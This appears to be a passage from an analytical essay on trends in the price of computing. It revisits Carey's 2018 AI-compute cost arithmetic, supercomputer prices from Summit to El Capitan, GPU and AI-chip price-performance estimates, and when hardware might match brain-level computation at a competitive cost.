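A 2018 forecast depended much less on the price trend. In May of that year, the AI company OpenAI estimated that the computing used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, the researcher Ryan Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford this growth.

If the computing used in the largest AI experiments doubles every 3.5 months, it grows tenfold in 0.97 years. Carey assumed that the price of computing would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years, taking the 4 from AI Impacts' long-run trend and the 12 from its Passmark data. The cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would grow from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go, to $200 billion in five to six years. That was 1% of US GDP, about the share the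 government had spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. A technology company that could spend $20 billion would reach its limit in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. If specialized hardware made computing another thousand times cheaper, the government could sustain the trend for up to ten years.

Carey's arithmetic contains a small slip. If the price falls tenfold every P years, the cost of the largest experiment rises tenfold every

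1 / (1/0.97 − 1/P) years

Carey used 0.97 in the formula instead of 1/0.97. The correct results are 1.05 years for P = 12 and 1.28 years for P = 4, so the cost reaches $200 billion after 4.5 to 5.5 years, about five months sooner than Carey calculated.

Neither this nor the choice of price trend affects the argument much. Tripling P from 4 to 12 years brings the government's limit forward by only one year, and raising it to 17 years, the slowest rate in the supercomputer estimate, brings the limit forward by another six weeks. The experiments were growing so fast that falling prices could offset only a small part of the increase. In the human-level hardware formula, by contrast, only falling prices bring the date closer, so a similar range of rates can change the answer by 30 years.

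The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, later reached a similar result. CSET's *AI and Compute* projected that if the trend in computing continued and prices stayed the same, the cost of a cutting-edge model would pass US GDP in June 2026. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, that would happen in May 2027. No model had come near that cost by late 2026, so the growth in computing must have slowed.

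## Supercomputer and AI chip prices from 2018 to 2026

Summit took first place on the TOP500 seven months after AI Impacts published its estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts Summit's cost at about $200 million in 2025 dollars, or $1.39 per GFLOPS. In 2018 dollars that is about $1.10 per GFLOPS, 63% less than TaihuLight's price two years earlier. If the price had fallen at a rate of tenfold every 13 to 17 years, it would have dropped by only 24% to 30% over those two years.

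### Top supercomputers after TaihuLight

The table below applies the 2017 method to later machines. Summit's speed comes from Sim and colleagues, and the other speeds come from TOP500 (2025). A dash marks a machine without a confirmed price.

| Machine | First listed | Price | Rmax (petaFLOPS) | Dollars per GFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | June 2018 | $200 million (2025 dollars) | 143.5 | $1.39 |
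| Fugaku | June 2020 | about $1,100 million (inferred) | 442 | $2.50 |
| Frontier | June 2022 | $600 million | 1,353 | $0.44 |
| Aurora | November 2023 | $500 million, or $200 million after a write-off | 1,012 | $0.49 or $0.20 |
| El Capitan | November 2024 | $600 million | 1,809 | $0.33 |
| JUPITER Booster | June 2025 | – | 1,000 | – |

El Capitan has the best-documented price. The US Department of Energy's *DOE’s NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019) announced the contract, and Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) gave the same figure when the laboratory dedicated the machine. From TaihuLight to El Capitan, the price per GFLOPS fell by a factor of 8.9 in 8.4 years, so the tenfold time is

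T = 8.42 / log₁₀(2.94 / 0.332) = 8.9 years

US consumer prices rose by about 31% over the same period, and adjusting for this inflation shortens the time for a tenfold fall in price to 7.9 years. If prices had fallen tenfold every 13 to 17 years, as AI Impacts estimated, the best price in November 2024 would have been $0.66 to $0.94 per GFLOPS, two to three times El Capitan's price per GFLOPS.

This result is much less sensitive to price errors than the 2017 one, because the interval is longer and the fall in price is larger. With a 30% error in TaihuLight's price, the time for a tenfold fall in price could be anywhere from 8.4 to 22 years in the 2017 estimate, but only 7.9 to 10.6 years here. Starting from Titan instead gives 9.8 years, or 7.8 if Titan cost $200 million.

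El Capitan's price is also uncertain. TaihuLight's 1.8 billion yuan included a building, while Livermore paid separately for new power and cooling. That project cost just under $100 million, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Road to El Capitan*. Adding $100 million to El Capitan's price lengthens the tenfold time to 9.6 years. The Next Platform also wrote that the department spent 20% more on Frontier and El Capitan than it had budgeted. The $600 million probably includes that increase, but if it doesn't, El Capitan cost $720 million and the tenfold time is 9.7 years.

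The delay probably helped the buyer. The 2019 contract was for a machine due in late 2022 with more than 1.5 exaFLOPS of sustained performance, and at that speed it would have cost up to $0.40 per GFLOPS. The machine arrived about two years late but was 20% faster than the contract's minimum.

El Capitan is a better guide than Aurora to what computing costs, although Aurora's price is nominally lower and AI Impacts' method, applied strictly, uses the best price on offer. After years of delays, Intel took a $300 million write-off on its $500 million Aurora contract. The Next Platform subtracts the write-off from the price, which leaves $200 million, or $0.20 per GFLOPS. At that price, the tenfold time since TaihuLight is between six and seven years. But a write-off is a loss in Intel's accounts and does not by itself establish what Argonne paid. Even if Argonne paid only $200 million, Intel's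 shareholders covered the rest, and later buyers cannot count on that.

Fugaku, the successor to the K computer, is expensive for much the same reason as the K computer was. Its price in the table is an inference from a reader's comment under The Next Platform's article. The reader estimated that the cost per teraFLOPS of peak speed in the article's data follows roughly

$100 million / (peak speed in teraFLOPS)^0.9

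and that Fugaku lies at about three times this line. With a peak of 537 petaFLOPS, that implies about $1.1 billion for the machine, so Fugaku was hardly cheaper per GFLOPS than TaihuLight. The reader attributed the high price to new technology, since Fugaku brought Arm processors into supercomputing and needed new vector units.

China's LineShine has led the TOP500 list since June 2026, at 2.198 exaFLOPS. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes its processors, memory, network, power use and floor area but gives no price, and neither do the TOP500's announcements. LineShine's price per GFLOPS would be lower than El Capitan's only if it cost less than about $730 million. It uses a custom Chinese processor, so any price would raise the question of who paid for the chip's design, as TaihuLight's did.

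The improvement is larger on HPCG, the benchmark that depends more on moving data. El Capitan reaches 17.41 petaFLOPS, which works out to about $34 per GFLOPS. TaihuLight cost about $740 per GFLOPS at the 0.371 petaFLOPS that Dongarra gives in the LineShine report, or $850 at the lower score of 0.32. Either way, the price fell tenfold about every six years. But much of the gain comes from TaihuLight's unusually weak performance on this test.

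### Why double precision may become more expensive

The Next Platform compared supercomputer prices again after the SC25 conference in November 2025. Its figures use peak double-precision speed and adjust the cost of older machines for inflation. El Capitan offered the most computing per dollar of any machine except the discounted Aurora. The Next Platform expects the next machines to be worse value, and wrote that $200 million will buy "a whole lot less" double-precision performance on the chips' ordinary vector units.

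Demand from AI companies is part of the reason, because it has made GPUs more expensive. The fast networks that now connect GPUs also add significantly to the cost of a cluster. A reader added that manufacturing progress is slowing and asked what Titan would have cost if Cray had been selling billions of dollars' worth of systems to AI customers.

Chip designers have also focused more on low precision. Laboratories can recover some of the lost speed by rewriting programs for tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply matrices, or by doing most of a calculation in fewer bits. Another option is the Ozaki method, which emulates 64-bit arithmetic on 8-bit integer units. If these methods work for most scientific programs, the price of native double precision will matter less to the laboratories, but adopting them takes programming work that a price per GFLOPS doesn't include.

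The forecast depends heavily on prices that The Next Platform guessed. It initially guessed $6 billion for Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs planned for Argonne, and $4 billion for Discovery, due at Oak Ridge in 2028. The $10 billion total exceeds the entire fiscal 2025 budget of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which was $8.24 billion, so The Next Platform suspects that the government will rent part of the machines instead of buying them. It also guessed that Horizon, a machine for the Texas Advanced Computing Center, accounts for about $200 million of a $457 million budget that includes space, power and cooling.

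Discovery's speed is also a guess. The Next Platform estimated it at 42.5 billion times that of the Cray 1A, or about 6.8 exaFLOPS. At $4 billion, Discovery would cost $0.59 per GFLOPS of peak speed, 2.8 times El Capitan's $0.21. But The Next Platform had also read that Discovery might cost only $500 million, or $0.07 per GFLOPS, about a third of El Capitan's figure. The reasons for expecting double-precision computing to get more expensive are plausible, but Discovery's price is too uncertain to confirm them.

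### GPUs and AI chips

The estimates for chips have become faster over time, mainly because researchers measured different things.

| Study | What it measures | Period | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs, single precision | 2011–2020 | 17 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs, half precision | 2015–2020 | 10 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs, half-precision fused multiply-add | 2015–2020 | 5 years |
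| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, single precision | 2006–2021 | 8.2 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best GPU each month, single precision | 2006–2021 | 9.8 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI chips sold, adjusted for precision | 2023–2025 | 5.8 years |

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) used 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs from Passmark. It discarded the cheapest 5% of prices in each short period, since these were often one-off sales, and fitted a trend to the lowest remaining prices. The fastest of its three trends was for fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Nvidia had recently added tensor cores, which perform only this operation. AI Impacts suspected that half precision was "catching up" as designers devoted more of the chip to it, which can happen only once.

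The lowest GPU launch price per single-precision GFLOPS had not fallen since 2017. AI Impacts offered $20 on Facebook to anyone who found a GPU priced below its previous minimum of $0.03 per GFLOPS, and nobody claimed the money.

Two years later Epoch AI found that single-precision speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew tenfold about every 8.2 years. This is about twice as fast as AI Impacts' trend of tenfold every 17 years, but Epoch fitted a line through all the GPUs in its data, while AI Impacts followed the cheapest available. When Epoch looked only at the best GPU each month, the tenfold time rose to 9.8 years. A similar method applied to AI Impacts' launch prices gave 12.5 years, which removes much of the disagreement. The rest is probably due to differences in the GPUs and years covered.

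The performance per dollar of GPUs that researchers used for machine learning improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years. Epoch thought part of the difference came from laboratories choosing better GPUs over time, and preferred 2.5 years as the rate for the hardware itself. Epoch excluded double precision because newer GPUs were so much slower at it, which is consistent with The Next Platform's concern.

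In 2026 Epoch AI changed the question from what chips cost to what buyers got for their money. For each quarter it added up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divided by the amount spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the number of bits scores no higher. The data cover 24 types of chip, with prices in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), which doubles performance per dollar every 1.7 years.

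Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, because most of the money went to one generation of chips. Nvidia's H100 and H200 accounted for 86% of spending at the end of 2023, and Epoch assumed that their price fell only slightly. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation, which accounted for 79% of spending by the end of 2025.

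The 49% rate thus depends largely on one change of chip generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, or a tenfold rise in 6.9 years. But a longer comparison supports the faster rate. Epoch calculates that Nvidia's GB300 gives 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its 2016 launch, or a tenfold rise about every 5.7 years.

At 16 bits, Epoch's figure for the average AI chip in late 2025 is about $0.011 per GFLOPS. The gaming desktop from October 2017 cost $0.027 per GFLOPS in half precision, so the average AI chip was only 2.4 times cheaper eight years later, even though Epoch's figure excludes the rest of the computer. AI chips have faster memory and better links to other chips, which large AI systems need but peak speed does not measure. They also sell at high margins. Google's TPU v6e gave 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the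 GB300, but Epoch based its price on what Google pays its manufacturing partners rather than what an outside customer would pay.

### AI machines outside the TOP500

The TOP500 is now less useful for tracking the price of AI computing. In November 2026 the top ten machines were the same as in June, and TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems on the whole list, the fewest ever. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the low turnover to AI data centers taking up the new hardware.

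Owners have to submit results themselves, and AI companies seldom do. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, this is because running Linpack takes a valuable machine away from paying work, and publishing the result would reveal to competitors how large the machine is.

The list can miss very fast machines such as Colossus, whose speed can be estimated from that of Microsoft's Eagle. Eagle uses the same family of Nvidia chips and is listed at 561 petaFLOPS. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives Eagle's 8-bit speed as 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS and Colossus's 16-bit speed as 2.0 × 10²⁰. An H100 runs twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, so Colossus is about 14 times as fast as Eagle. If it ran Linpack as efficiently as Eagle, it would reach nearly 8 exaFLOPS, more than three times LineShine's score. With $7 billion of hardware, it would cost about $0.90 per GFLOPS, nearly three times as much as El Capitan.

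The ranking also changes with precision. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), LineShine ranks only fourth on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision variant of Linpack, with less than half of El Capitan's speed. Eagle and Fugaku are fairly close on Linpack, but Eagle is almost seven times faster at 8-bit precision.

For AI supercomputers as a group, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that 16-bit performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025, while inflation-adjusted hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9. Dividing the first factor by the second implies that performance per dollar grew 32% a year, or tenfold every 8.4 years. This is close to El Capitan's inflation-adjusted 7.9 years, though the two figures use different numerical precisions. Using the ends of the published intervals, the annual growth in performance per dollar could be anywhere from 14% to 50%.

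Comparing the leading machines at the start and end of the period suggests slower progress. Colossus had more than 50 times Summit's 16-bit performance but cost 35 times as much, so performance per dollar rose by a factor of only about 1.6 in six years. Government laboratories often get larger discounts, which may explain part of this. El Capitan has 22% of Colossus's 16-bit performance for about 9% of the cost, and its contract dates from before the AI boom. The cost of Colossus is also an estimate, and according to the study, 90% of its cost estimates should be within a factor of three of the true cost.

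### The brain comparison with newer prices

In 2017 AI Impacts calculated that hardware would match the brain at a competitive cost once a dollar bought 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS. At the newer prices, a dollar buys more than the lower limit in some cases and less in others.

| Hardware | Type of speed figure | FLOPS per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip sold in late 2025 | 16-bit peak, chip only | 8.8 × 10¹⁰ |
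| Colossus | 16-bit peak, whole system | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| El Capitan | Double precision, measured on Linpack | 0.3 × 10¹⁰ |

The average AI chip is well inside the range, and stays there even if it runs at 40% of its peak speed, the rate that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes for AI training. The chip's price excludes the server and the network, but the price of Colossus includes both and is also inside the range.

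El Capitan, whose price is the closest match to the units of the brain estimate, just misses the lowest cost threshold. It would have had to cost about $450 million instead of $600 million. Size is no longer the obstacle, since El Capitan is about five times as fast as the highest of these brain estimates. Reaching the highest threshold requires another 43-fold fall in price. At the rate of decline from TaihuLight to El Capitan, that would take until about 2039, and longer if The Next Platform is right about the next machines.
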